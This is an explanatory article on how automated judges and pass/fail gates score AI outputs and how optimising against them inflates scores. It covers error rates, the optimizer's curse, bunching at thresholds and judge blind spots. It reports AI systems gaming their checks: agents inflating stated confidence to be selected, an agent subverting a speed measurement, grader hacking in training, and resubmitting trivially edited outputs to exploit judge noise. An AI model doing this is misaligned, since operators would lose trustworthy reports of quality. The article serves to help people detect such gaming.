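# How optimising against an automated judge changes the outputs it evaluates

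## Automated judges, gates and selected outputs

An automated judge is a program that scores or accepts the outputs of an AI system in place of a person. It is usually a language model, a reward model (a model that predicts how highly people would rate an output) or a suite of software tests. A gate is a rule that releases an output only if the judge accepts it or scores it at or above a set threshold. Organisations use gates where outputs arrive faster than people can review them. But operators usually retry, select or train until something passes, so the outputs that pass are not a fair sample of what the system produces.

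Most programmers already work with a gate. GitHub's *About protected branches* describes how the owners of a code repository can block changes from being merged into a branch until every required status check passes. If the checks run a test suite, the test suite is the judge. The gate depends only on the status of each check, and a skipped check satisfies the requirement just as a successful one does.

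A firm might have one language model write research reports and another score them out of 10, then release any report that scores 8 or more. OpenAI's *Graders*, a developer guide to a feature the company is now retiring, describes this kind of judge. The developer writes a grading prompt, chooses the grading model, and sets the score range and pass threshold. Other gates act on a whole system. In *Agent Capsules* (2026), a stronger model scores the output of a pipeline of several AI agents from 0 to 1, and the gate switches the pipeline to a different mode if the average score falls below 0.75. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, Maiorano (2026) promoted a new build of a marketing assistant only if it met all of five thresholds, including a task success rate of at least 80% and a safety pass rate of at least 95%.

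### Counting a judge's errors

True quality is what the operator wants the judge to measure. A more reliable check, such as expert review or a fuller test suite, determines it. Suppose experts sort 1,000 first-draft reports into good and bad, and the judge scores the same reports without seeing the experts' labels.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good reports | 630 | 70 | 700 |
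| Bad reports | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| Total | 690 | 310 | 1,000 |

The true acceptance rate, often called the "true positive rate" or "sensitivity", is the share of good outputs that the judge accepts, here 630 of 700, or 90%. The false acceptance rate is the share of bad outputs that the judge accepts, here 60 of 300, or 20%. The gate's precision is the share of accepted outputs that are good, here 630 of 690, or 91%. Precision is the figure that matters to the people who receive the reports, since they never see the rejected ones.

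Precision depends on the writer as well as the judge. If a weaker writer produces 200 good reports in 1,000, the same judge accepts 180 good reports and 160 bad ones. Its acceptance rates for good and bad reports are unchanged, but precision falls to 53%.

People who validate judges often report none of these three figures. They report agreement, the share of all verdicts that match the experts', which in the table is 870 of 1,000, or 87%. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that a judge with agreement r can put the overall pass rate wrong by as much as 1 − r in either direction. At 87% agreement, all 130 errors could be false acceptances, in which case the judge passes 830 reports and precision is 84%. If all 130 are false rejections, it passes 570 reports, all of them good. The pass rate can also mislead. In the table it is 69%, close to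 the true 70%, only because 60 wrong acceptances nearly offset 70 wrong rejections.

The judge's acceptance rates also change when the outputs change. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) gives an example in which the new version of a system has a true pass rate of 65%, two percentage points higher than the old version's. If the judge's true acceptance rate is three points lower on the new version's outputs, this improvement is measured as a loss of a quarter of a point.

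### Three ways of optimising against a judge

Retry until pass means generating or revising outputs until one passes the gate. Best-of-n means generating n outputs and keeping the one with the highest score, whether or not there is a threshold. Training on the score adjusts the AI system itself to score well, which affects all its later outputs.

*Graders* covers the last of these, since developers can use the same judge to test a model and to fine-tune it. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) gives an example of retrying. Its benchmark needed answers with a planted error that was hard to spot, so a filter required a subtlety score of at least 4 out of 5, with up to three regenerations. After these attempts, 431 of 2,092 items (20.6%) still fell short. One author checked each of them by hand, and the benchmark kept them with a flag. Any cap on retries leaves some items like these, and the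 operator has to decide what to do with them.

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Retrying, selecting and training all make the judge's score a target, though to different degrees. OpenAI warns developers about "grader hacking", in which a model in training learns to exploit weaknesses in the grader and then scores highly with the grader but poorly with human experts.

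### A normal model of quality and score

Some of the loss needs no exploitation at all. A simple model is enough to produce it, and the same model is useful for working out how a gate will behave. Write q for the true quality of an output and s for the judge's score. True quality follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score is true quality plus an error e:

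s = q + e

The error is also normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and is independent of q. The judge is therefore unbiased, meaning its errors average zero for outputs of any given quality.

What is the expected quality of an output that scores s? The operator sees only the sum of q and e. These two quantities have the same distribution, so neither has a better claim to the sum than the other, and on average each accounts for half of it:

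E[q | s] = s/2

In general, the expected true quality is the score s multiplied by the ratio of the variance of true quality to the variance of the score, here 1/(1 + 1). It would be 0.8s for a more accurate judge whose error has a standard deviation of 0.5, and 0.2s for a less accurate one whose error has a standard deviation of 2. Individual outputs scatter around the expected value; in the main case, the standard deviation of true quality at a given score is about 0.71.

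Suppose the average report has a true quality of 6 on the firm's ten-point scale, and the standard deviation of true quality is one point, ignoring the ends of the scale. A report that scores 8 is two points above average, but its expected true quality is 7. The chance that its true quality is at least 8 is about 8%.

This is regression toward the mean. A score is extreme partly because the quality is extreme and partly because the error is. If the firm scored the report again with an independent error, only the quality could be expected to carry over, so the expected second score would be 7 even though the report had not changed. Low scores are affected in the opposite direction, so a report that scores 4 has an expected quality of 5.

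Whether a second scoring brings a new error depends on the kind of error. Judge noise varies between scorings of the same output, and averaging several verdicts reduces it. *Agent Capsules* measured this noise by scoring three pairs of outputs seven times each, and found standard deviations of 0.012 to 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1. These are small, but they measure only how repeatable the verdicts are. A blind spot is a kind of fault that the judge misses every time, so averaging doesn't reduce it. Maiorano found clear examples in a check of 60 cases, where a language-model judge agreed with the release gate little more than would be expected by chance (a kappa of 0.13, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Much of the disagreement came from slow responses and misrouted requests, neither of which shows in the text that the judge reads.

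Adding a different judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language-model judges with classifier-like ones on nine human-labelled datasets. On criteria with graded answers, the two kinds agreed with each other more than with the human labels, and each vendor's more capable model repeated the same errors. The error term e includes both noise and blind spots. Their mixture affects what an operator can do about the error, but not the s/2 result.

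### The optimizer's curse

When someone chooses outputs for their high scores, those scores systematically overstate the outputs' quality because of regression toward the mean. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed this for decisions in general. If a decision maker estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate, that option will on average be worth less than its estimate, even when every estimate is unbiased.

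Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) sets out the proof in a few lines, comparing the chosen option with the truly best one. The chosen option has an estimate at least as high and a true value no higher, so its overstatement is at least as large. The truly best option's overstatement averages zero, so the chosen option's averages at least zero.

The average overstatement depends on how many options there are and how much their true values differ. When all have the same true value and the estimates have a standard deviation of 1, it is 0.56 with two options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. Differences in true value reduce it, though less than the original paper indicated. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected their figures for three evenly spaced options, raising the overstatement at a spacing of one standard deviation from 0.22 to 0.54.

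In the normal model, the expected overstatement is half the score's distance above the average of 6. The highest-scoring of ten reports scores 8.2 on average and is worth 7.1. Selection still helps, since a report picked at random is worth 6 on average.

A gate is open to the same problem, even though it does not look for the maximum. Marks (2013), in *The Satisficer's Curse*, describes the overvaluation that arises whenever someone chooses an uncertain prospect because its estimate exceeds a positive threshold. At a threshold of 8, about 7.9% of the firm's first drafts pass, with an average score of 8.6 but an average true quality of 7.3. If a "good" draft is one with a true quality of 8 or more, the judge's false acceptance rate is only 6.6%. But the gate's precision, the share of accepted drafts that are good, is 18%, because barely 2% of all drafts are good. About two thirds of the accepted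 drafts have a true quality of at least 7, so the gate would work better for a firm content with that level.

Smith and Winkler propose shrinking each estimate toward what was plausible beforehand, which in this model means halving the score's distance from the average. The pass mark would have to be 10 for a report that just meets it to have an expected quality of 8, and about one first draft in 430 would pass. Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to supply the probability distributions. The example assumes the firm knows them, but a real operator has to estimate them from labelled outputs.

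The model's judge is also better than some real ones. Its scores correlate with true quality at 0.71, and under best-of-n it captures 71% of the improvement that perfect selection would bring. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) measured this fraction for a language-model judge choosing among four answers to each of 5,000 prompts, and found 21%. The judge's overall correlation with the reference labels was 0.47, but much of that came from differences between prompts, which do not help in choosing among answers to one prompt. Within a prompt, the correlation was 0.27. Coarse scores further weakened selection, producing ties in 67% of comparisons between pairs of answers.

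The s/2 rule holds under retrying and best-of-n if every draft is a fresh, independent draw, because the choice then depends on the score alone. It may fail under training, or under revision guided by the judge's comments, because both can change the mixture of quality and error behind a given score. If the system finds a blind spot in the judge, a higher score may bring no improvement in quality.

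Three claims about gates under optimisation pressure are worth testing. The first is that optimised outputs, those that remain after retrying, selection or training against the judge, gather near the threshold, with an excess just above it called bunching. The second is that the judge is least reliable near the threshold. The third is that a validation set of labelled outputs sampled before optimisation misstates the judge's reliability on the optimised outputs it passes. None of these claims is true by definition. For instance, a blind spot in the judge can lift a bad output's score far above the threshold, into the range an operator would be least inclined to check.

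## Predicting where optimised outputs fall on the judge's scale

Whether optimised outputs cluster near the pass mark depends on how the system produces each new attempt and what makes it stop. Most accepted outputs can end up close to the pass mark if the system writes fresh drafts, makes small revisions or deliberately targets that score. If it searches for the highest possible score, they end up well above the pass mark.

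In the report-writing firm example, again using the normal model, the judge's scores for first drafts average 6, with a standard deviation of about 1.41. The gate releases reports that score 8 or more.

### Fresh drafts

Suppose the system writes every draft from scratch and stops at the first one that passes. Let p be the probability that a draft passes. The probability that the first k − 1 drafts fail, and that draft k passes with a score in some range A above the threshold, is

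(1 − p)^(k − 1) × P(s in A)

Adding this up over every k gives P(s in A)/p. This is a truncated distribution: the original distribution of scores with everything below the threshold cut off and the rest scaled up to total 100%. An accepted report has this same spread of possible scores whether it was the second draft or the fiftieth.

In the firm's case, 7.9% of drafts score at least 8 but only 1.7% score at least 9, so about 78% of accepted reports are within a point of the threshold, and about half are within half a point. By the s/2 rule, the accepted reports' average score of 8.64 corresponds to an average true quality of 7.32.

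| Threshold | Drafts that pass | Average drafts needed | Accepted reports within 1 point of threshold | Average accepted score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 76% | 1.3 | 34% | 6.58 | 6.29 |
| 6 | 50% | 2 | 52% | 7.13 | 6.56 |
| 7 | 24% | 4.2 | 67% | 7.83 | 6.92 |
| 8 | 7.9% | 13 | 78% | 8.64 | 7.32 |
| 9 | 1.7% | 59 | 86% | 9.51 | 7.75 |

Under a stricter gate, accepted reports score closer to the threshold, because a normal tail thins faster the further out it goes. At a lenient threshold of 5, by contrast, most drafts pass at the first attempt and two thirds of the accepted ones score above 6. If scores fell off exponentially instead, the share of accepted reports within a point of the threshold would be the same at every threshold in the tail. A heavier tail would spread accepted reports further up the scale.

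Topics also differ in difficulty. Suppose drafts average 5 on half of the firm's topics and 7 on the other half, with the same spread as before. If the firm wrote one draft per topic, 93% of the accepted reports would come from easy topics, and 68% of the total would score within a point of the threshold. If the firm retries every topic until it passes, half of the accepted reports come from hard topics, and the share within a point of the threshold rises to 77%. Pooling all first drafts and keeping only those that pass would still give 68%, so a forecast should work topic by topic and then combine the results.

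The gate removes drafts that score below 8 but doesn't push any draft over that threshold, so this kind of gathering is not yet bunching. In a log of every draft, including the rejected ones, the counts fall smoothly across the threshold, with no excess just above it. Of 1,000 drafts, about 66 score between 7.5 and 8 and about 40 score between 8 and 8.5, a drop that matches the slope of the bell curve.

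### Small revisions

Many systems revise a draft instead of starting again. Abraham Wald, who founded sequential analysis in the 1940s, studied a similar process, in which an inspector adds up evidence item by item and stops once the total crosses a boundary. The overshoot is the amount by which the total passes the boundary. Wald's approximations ignore it, which causes little error when each item adds little to the total.

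The final score exceeds the threshold by less than the last revision added. Before that revision the score was below the threshold, or the system would already have stopped.

Say each revision adds between 0 and 0.5 points, with every amount equally likely. Then no report that starts below 8 can finish above 8.5. For a report that starts several steps below the threshold, the average overshoot is close to the mean squared step divided by twice the mean step:

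0.083 / (2 × 0.25) = 0.17

The average overshoot is more than half of the average step, because a large step is more likely than a small one to cross the pass mark. Wald also showed that the expected total gain equals the expected number of steps times the mean step. A report that starts at 6 gains 2.17 points on average and so takes about 8.7 revisions to pass.

Revisions can also make a report worse. If the changes in score are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, accepted reports overshoot the threshold by about 0.29 points on average. In both cases, accepted reports score much closer to the threshold than accepted fresh drafts, which overshoot it by an average of 0.64 points. Revision also increases the number of reports just above the threshold, since many of them started well below 8.

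The relevant step is the change in the recorded score, which includes judge noise. The noise that *Agent Capsules* measured would come to between 0.1 and 0.3 points on a ten-point scale. A loop that rescores a report after a trivial edit can therefore raise its score from 7.9 to 8.1 without improving the report. A revision that rewrites the whole report is close to a fresh draft, so its overshoot is correspondingly large. An operator can tell which case applies by plotting the change in score between attempts.

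### Aiming for the threshold

So far the system has used the threshold only to decide when to stop. A person or an AI agent that knows the rule can also aim for the threshold. Strategic classification is the study of how people change what they submit when they know how a classifier will judge it.

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models optimisation against a classifier as a game. One player, Jury, publishes a rule that accepts or rejects inputs. The other, Contestant, sees the rule and can change the input before submitting it, but each change carries a penalty. Acceptance counts as +1 and rejection as −1, so turning a rejection into an acceptance gains 2. If the rule already accepts the input, Contestant leaves it alone. Otherwise, Contestant finds the change that would earn acceptance with the smallest penalty, and makes it only if that penalty is less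 than 2.

In one example, a school admits children based on the number of books in their home, because this predicts how well they will do. Parents can buy books that nobody reads. Under the model, they buy exactly enough to reach the cutoff, because more books would cost money without improving the child's chance of admission.

The same reasoning applies to a writing agent that gains only from passing and has to spend computing time on every improvement. Suppose the computing time needed to raise a report's score by one point is worth as much to the agent as passing. The agent then raises drafts that would have scored between 7 and 8 to exactly 8 and leaves all others unchanged, so no reports score between 7 and 8. In the normal model, it raises 16% of drafts and another 7.9% pass unaided, so two thirds of accepted reports score exactly 8.

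The drafts that moved up to 8 had an average true quality of 6.7 before the changes. Their average is now 7.3 if the changes improved the reports as much as they raised the scores, or still 6.7 if the changes only exploited the judge. A fresh draft that happened to score 8 would have an expected quality of 7. A spike at the threshold therefore shows that outputs moved, but not how much they improved.

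*Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) gives some reason to suspect the worse case. It models people who choose between real improvement, which takes more effort but is certain to work, and manipulation, which takes less effort but may fail. In every type of equilibrium in the model, people already close to the threshold choose manipulation, because they need only a small gain and manipulation is likely enough to provide it.

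An operator might respond by sending borderline outputs to a person. *When In Doubt, Abstain* (2025) analyses this kind of rule, in which the classifier makes no decision if a score is too close to the boundary. In the one-dimensional case, people who change their score move to the lowest value that passes and avoids the undecided band. Under this model, if the firm sent reports scoring between 8 and 8.5 to an editor, and the agent gained only from passing without review, the spike would move to 8.5.

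In *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021) prove that if people know the rule and respond perfectly, the resulting distribution must have a break and an empty stretch below the threshold, unless nobody moves at all. The break remains even if people respond only approximately or face different costs. Since many real distributions have no such break, the paper proposes a model in which each person aims at a slightly wrong threshold. Some then stop short and fail while others overshoot, so the results form a smooth hump instead of a spike at the threshold. A writing agent that has to guess the judge's score should produce a hump like this, while one that can call the judge before submitting could produce a spike.

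### Searching for the highest score

Best-of-n doesn't stop when a draft reaches the threshold, so it can select outputs that score far above it, especially when n is large. When the firm keeps the best of ten drafts, 56% of the chosen reports pass, and 72% of those score within a point of the threshold. When it keeps the best of 100, nearly every chosen report passes and 82% score 9 or more. An operator who sees few scores near the threshold therefore can't conclude that the gate is under little optimisation pressure.

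Training has a similar effect if the reward keeps rising with the score. If the reward depends only on passing, points above the threshold earn nothing directly, but aiming higher makes a pass more likely. Suppose the threshold is 8 and a trained model's reports vary in score with a standard deviation of 0.5. The reports have to average about 8.8 to pass 95% of the time. Training for reliable passes can therefore raise the average score well above the threshold, so that fewer reports score just above it than would after small revisions.

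The bunching claim therefore applies to systems that stop once they pass, or that must give something up for each extra point. For systems that keep maximising their score, the scores to watch are those at the top of the scale.

### Bunching in exams and published research

A long-running example comes from research, where the p-value is the score. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. By convention, a result is "significant" if its p-value is below 0.05. Journals publish significant results more readily, so 0.05 acts as a threshold for publication.

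Brodeur, Lé and colleagues (2016), in *Star Wars: The Empirics Strike Back*, collected about 50,000 tests from three leading economics journals. They found too few p-values between 0.10 and 0.25 and too many just below 0.05. The surplus was 10% to 20% of the tests that were only just significant. They concluded that journals' preference for strong results could not explain the whole pattern, because rejecting weak results would have produced a cut-off tail. They interpreted the pattern as a sign that some economists had chosen the specification that made a result significant.

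Scores on New York's high school exit exams could be controlled more precisely, because teachers graded the papers and knew the scores that students needed. Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019) estimated in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* that teachers had inflated about 40% of the scores near the cutoffs. Jagadeesan and colleagues recount that the breaks in the score distribution at the cutoffs disappeared after grading reforms in 2012 largely removed teachers' opportunity to adjust scores. Students still wanted to pass as much as before, but they could not control their own scores as precisely as teachers had.

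Two other cases in the same paper show no break at the threshold. In a 2003 dataset of FICO credit scores, which run from 300 to 850, the distribution was smooth around 620, the cutoff lenders commonly used for their best loans. Some lenders may have used other cutoffs or looked at other information, which would weaken any effect. Yelp rounds restaurant ratings to the nearest half star, so a restaurant just below a rounding point has a reason to post fake reviews. A study of those ratings found no significant jump at the rounding points.

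The exams differ from the other cases because the teachers knew the exact cutoff and directly controlled the score. An AI agent that can see its score and edit its output until it passes is in a similar position, although it controls the text and not the score. An agent that submits once, without seeing a score, is more like a borrower with a credit record. The human evidence therefore supports predicting sharp bunching only for systems that get fast, precise feedback from the judge.

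### Evidence from AI systems

AI agents that analyse data sometimes behave like the economists. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026), agents had to decide whether one variable affected another in datasets where the first explained only 1% of the variation in the second. The vast majority of their "yes" conclusions arose because the agent had misread what a p-value means, had tried several models and relied on the most significant, or both. Relying on the most significant of several models produces bunching, but the study does not measure whether the agents' p-values bunched just below 0.05.

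Zhou, Zhang and colleagues tested responses to a cutoff more directly in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). Six language-model agents each supplied material for a web search query, and a coordinator chose the two agents that stated the highest confidence. For 200 queries, the researchers kept each agent's material and initial confidence fixed, then asked the same model to state its confidence again under different payoffs.

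When the payoff depended only on selection, stated confidence rose by 0.218 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with a neutral repeat of the question, and 95.8% of the agents that had been below the cutoff crossed it. The researchers then added a Brier score, which penalises the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. With this penalty, confidence rose by only 0.070, but 51.6% still crossed the cutoff. The material could not change, so none of these increases reflected better work.

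According to the paper, the penalty falls short because the benefit of selection is fixed, while the expected penalty for exaggerating grows with the square of the exaggeration, so for an agent close enough to the cutoff, the penalty is always smaller than the benefit. In a simulation of 50 cases near a cutoff, a payoff-maximising program chose the reports in place of a language model. All eligible cases crossed the cutoff when only selection counted, 28% crossed with the Brier penalty, and none crossed under the paper's own payment rule, which cancels the benefit of selection and charges agents for displacing others.

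These results show that language-model agents can respond strongly to a cutoff, but they record only how often agents crossed it, not how far above it they landed. An agent that can exaggerate without penalty has no reason to stop just above the cutoff. The cutoff here also depends on what the other agents report, whereas an ordinary gate has a fixed one.

A counterexample comes from *INFERENCEBENCH* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents have two hours to make a language model run faster on a given machine. Shortcuts such as storing the model's numbers at very low precision can increase speed but make the answers worse. A quality gate therefore requires the faster system to keep at least 95% of the original's accuracy on 500 multiple-choice questions. An AI judge separately checks each run for cheating.

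Of 180 runs, 117 passed both checks. Only one of those scored less than two percentage points above the 95% accuracy requirement, whereas an agent that traded accuracy for speed as far as the rules allowed would have finished just above 95%. No run narrowly missed the requirement either, since lowering it to 60% would not have let any more runs pass.

This is evidence against a universal tendency to bunch, though it has limits. The agents were maximising speed, and accuracy was only a constraint. They also searched very little. The median run tried a single non-default configuration of the most popular serving software, and an ordinary parameter search given the same time found faster systems. A more thorough search might have used more of the permitted loss in accuracy. The test at 97% also doesn't establish a wide margin. In one run the original model answered 128 questions correctly, so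 the 95% and 97% requirements differed by only about three questions.

That same run looks most like a deliberate attempt to just meet the accuracy threshold. It needed 121.6 correct answers and had 122. It also reported generating 118 million tokens (the word fragments that language models produce) per second because it had subverted the speed measurement, and the cheating check caught it. One case can't show whether the agent aimed for the accuracy threshold or reached it by chance.

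Other gates have no scale on which outputs could bunch. For example, a test suite that requires every test to pass gives all accepted programs the same result. *AGENTLENS* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,136 coding-agent runs that had passed such tests and scored how each agent had worked. It rated 20.2% of the runs "Ideal", 69.1% "Solid" and 10.7% "Lucky". Lucky runs had faults such as blind retries or missing verification, and their share ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% across eight models. These ratings apply to the process, so a lucky run may still have produced a sound program, and they do not measure where outputs fall on the gate's own scale.

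None of these studies plots a language-model judge's scores on both sides of its threshold before and after optimisation. The prediction that scores will bunch near the threshold is therefore based on the models above and the human cases, and an operator who needs to know whether this happens with a particular judge has to measure it.

### Testing for excess mass

The firm can run the test from its own logs if it keeps the scores of rejected drafts as well as accepted ones. It can plot one histogram for first drafts and another for released reports, using the same bins for both and placing a bin edge at the threshold of 8. Removing the part of the first histogram below the threshold and scaling up the rest gives the distribution that fresh drafts would produce. If the system retries each topic until a draft passes, every topic should count equally in this baseline.

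Suppose the firm has released 400 reports, of which 260 score between 8 and 8.5 and 140 score higher. Under the normal model, 51% of accepted fresh drafts, or 204 out of 400, would score between 8 and 8.5, but the observed share is 65%. If the baseline is exactly right, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, so the gap is 5.6 standard errors, far too large to be chance.

Economists measure bunching at a cutoff by using scores farther away to predict how many should fall next to it. If the 140 reports above 8.5 got there without aiming for the cutoff or small-step revision, we would expect about 146 reports between 8 and 8.5. There are 260, so the excess mass is about 114 reports, or 29% of all reports released.

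The baseline is usually the less precise of the two estimates being compared. Only about 79 of a thousand first drafts pass, so the 51% has a standard error of 5.6 points. Allowing for error in both estimates, the gap falls to 2.3 standard errors. With 5,000 first drafts, it would be about 4. A firm with a strict gate therefore needs many more first drafts than released reports, or a model of the tail that it has checked against the data.

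Another common approach, McCrary's density test, checks for a sudden jump in the number of observations at a cutoff. The test is informative when run on the full log of independent drafts, where the counts should change smoothly across the threshold and a jump suggests that the system already targets the pass mark as it writes. It is uninformative when run on released reports alone, because the gate has discarded everything below 8 and the test would always find a jump there.

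Coarse scores can produce a false alarm. If the judge mostly awards whole points, first drafts may already cluster at 8, so the test should use the actual first-draft counts instead of a smooth curve. The calculation can also be repeated at 7 and 9, where there is no gate. An excess of the same size there suggests that the excess at 8 comes from how the judge assigns scores. A stronger check is to randomly assign half of the topics to a threshold of 7.5 without changing the judge. If the excess moves with the threshold, it is a response to the gate.

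When outputs must pass a significance test, the operator can rerun the whole search. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) replays both the agent and its chosen analysis on subsamples of the original data. The method uses these replays to estimate how much more likely the agent is to select an analysis when the result looks favourable, then corrects the reported p-value accordingly. The paper finds that agents are sometimes cautious about selective reporting on their own, but not reliably enough to replace the correction.

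## Measuring how the judge's errors vary with the score

Outputs that cluster just above the threshold do more harm if the judge is less reliable there than elsewhere. Whether it is less reliable there depends on the kind of error. Noise in the judge's scores mostly changes the verdict on outputs whose true quality is close to the threshold, while a blind spot can let a very bad output through with a high score.

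### Noise and distance from the threshold

Take the firm's gate again, with a threshold of 8 and a judge error that has a standard deviation of one point. Suppose for now that all of this error is noise, and that a good report is one with a true quality of at least 8. The judge reaches the wrong verdict only when the error is large enough to carry the score across the threshold. A report with a true quality of 7 needs an error of at least +1 to pass. If d is the distance between true quality and the threshold, and σ is the standard deviation of the error, the chance of a wrong verdict is

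Φ(−d/σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. With σ = 1, the chance is 50% at the threshold, about 16% one point away and about 2% two points away. With σ = 0.5, it is already down to 2% at one point.

Most drafts are mediocre, so wrong acceptances are less concentrated near the threshold than these chances suggest. Of the bad first drafts that the gate accepts, 58% have a true quality between 7 and 8, 37% between 6 and 7, and 5% below 6.

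The operator sees only the score. The next table uses the normal model to give the chance that a report with a given score is good, first if the firm requires a true quality of at least 8 and then if it requires only 7.

| Score | Chance that true quality is at least 8 | Chance that true quality is at least 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.2% | 8% |
| 7 | 2% | 24% |
| 8 | 8% | 50% |
| 9 | 24% | 76% |
| 10 | 50% | 92% |

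If the firm requires 8, the error rate jumps at the threshold, from about 8% of rejections just below it to about 92% of acceptances just above it. If the firm requires only 7, the verdict is wrong half the time at a score of 8, and the error rate falls equally fast as scores move away from 8 in either direction. Under either standard, the accepted reports most likely to be bad are those just above the threshold.

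### Blind spots far from the threshold

Suppose a report relies on an invented source. Experts rate it 3, but the judge doesn't check sources, so it gives the report 9 and passes it every time. If the judge's only error were noise, a report with a true quality of 3 would reach the pass mark of 8 about once in 3.5 million scorings.

"Least reliable near the threshold" therefore describes noise but not blind spots, which can cause errors at any score. Small errors can also be consistent. A judge that always adds 0.3 points for bullet lists changes the verdict only on reports less than 0.3 points short of the threshold, but averaging its scores does not remove the error.

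Optimisation exploits both noise and blind spots. A report with a true quality of 7 has a 16% chance of passing on one scoring. If the system resubmits it five times with trivial edits, and the noise is independent each time, the chance that at least one of the five passes is 58%.

Suppose the judge has a blind spot for invented sources, which appear in 1% of drafts, and all of these drafts score above 8. If the system writes new drafts until one scores above 8, about 11% of released reports will contain an invented source, because few other drafts score that high. If it instead picks the best of 100 drafts, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them has the fault. Training can also make the system produce the fault more often.

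### Close calls between two answers

In Landesberg's best-of-4 test, the judge captured only 21% of the possible improvement, which shows how hard it can be to rank answers of similar quality. The judge, GPT-5, scored each answer from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, so it tied far more pairs than the reference labels, which tied only 16%. It picked the best answer for 31.6% of prompts, compared with about 25% for a random pick. The overall correlation hid this weakness because differences between prompts made up 74% of the variation in the judge's scores and 81% of the variation in the labels.

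In a separate test on 7,000 pairs of answers, the same judge compared the two answers side by side and picked the better one. Its accuracy rose from 66.3% when the gap in quality was small to 94.1% when it was large. Here each answer is judged against the other instead of against a threshold. Both scores contain an error, so the difference between them has an error with a standard deviation of 1.41. The normal model therefore predicts a similar rise, with the judge picking the better answer 76% of the time when it is better by one point and 92% when it is better by two.

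Easy cases in a test can hide a judge's poor accuracy on close calls. When Landesberg added deliberately unhelpful answers to the best-of-4 data, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, and the share of untied pairs in the right order rose from 67.6% to 88.2%. But the judge was no better at separating similar answers. An operator who tests a judge only on excellent and terrible reports learns little about its verdicts near 8.

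A large gap between the top two scores was also a poor sign of safety. On a sample of 500 prompts, the gap had almost no correlation (0.01) with how much the operator would gain by consulting the reference labels. Errors were slightly less common when the gap was large, but they tended to be more serious.

The main result comes from one fixed judge, and others did better or worse. On a shared sample of 500 prompts, five judges captured between 19% and 69% of the possible improvement, with GPT-5.2 capturing the highest share. The reference labels are only a proxy for true quality. The study also selected only once from a fixed set of answers, so it cannot show how a judge performs after a system has repeatedly optimised against it.

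### Judges that rarely reject

Some judges wrongly accept far more outputs than they wrongly reject. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) asked 14 language models to write feedback on 366 buggy Python programs by high school students. Each model then judged the feedback from all 14. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models to provide a standard for checking the judges.

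Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. The main exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which rejected 53.5% of the invalid feedback but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback.

Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so the judge's weakness at rejecting invalid feedback barely affected its overall accuracy. The table shows the results for 1,000 items when a judge accepts 96% of valid items and rejects 25% of invalid ones.

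| | 7.5% of items invalid | 50% of items invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Valid items accepted | 888 of 925 | 480 of 500 |
| Invalid items accepted | 56 of 75 | 375 of 500 |
| Agreement with experts | 90.7% | 60.5% |
| Precision | 94% | 56% |

In the first column, a program that accepted everything would agree with the experts 92.5% of the time, more often than the judge does. An operator therefore needs to measure the false acceptance rate directly, which requires enough bad examples.

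The study also gives direct evidence that the judges share blind spots. All 14 missed the same 26% of the invalid items. If each judge independently missed 75% of the invalid items, all 14 would miss the same one less than 2% of the time. Because of these shared errors, majority voting rejected only 19.2% of invalid feedback. Some of the 26% may be due to missing verdicts, since 3.5% of verdicts were still missing after the researchers repaired the data.

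More recent judges differ widely. In *VetScore* (2026), experts found that the supplied excerpts did not support almost half of the claims in a set of answers to veterinary questions. Some open-weight judges flagged only around 20%, while Gemini 3.6 Flash came closest to the experts.

*D3-Gym* (2026) found the opposite bias. Its GPT-5.2 judge disagreed with a human on four of 52 outputs, each time rejecting something the human had accepted. But the reported figures imply that only 21 or 22 of the outputs were bad, so the judge's false acceptance rate could plausibly be as high as 13%, even though it wrongly accepted none of them.

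### Repeating the same verdict

An operator can measure noise without expert labels by running the judge many times on the same input. Yagubyan (2026) did this in *The Coin Flip Judge?* with two older models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. Each model compared two answers 50 times for each of 29 tasks. The flip rate, the share of verdicts that differed from the most common one, averaged 13.6%.

This average combines 14 tasks with a mean flip rate of 2.9% and 15 with a mean of 23.6%. The study deliberately paired answers of similar quality, so most of its comparisons were close. It also randomised which answer came first, so some flips may reflect a preference for one position rather than noise.

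When the judges scored single answers, repeated scores had a standard deviation of about 0.6 on a ten-point scale. With that much noise, a report whose scores average 7.7 would pass a threshold of 8 about 31% of the time.

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Setting it to 0 cut the average flip rate to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Repeatable verdicts can still be arbitrary, though, since rewording the judge's instructions without changing their meaning altered the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases.

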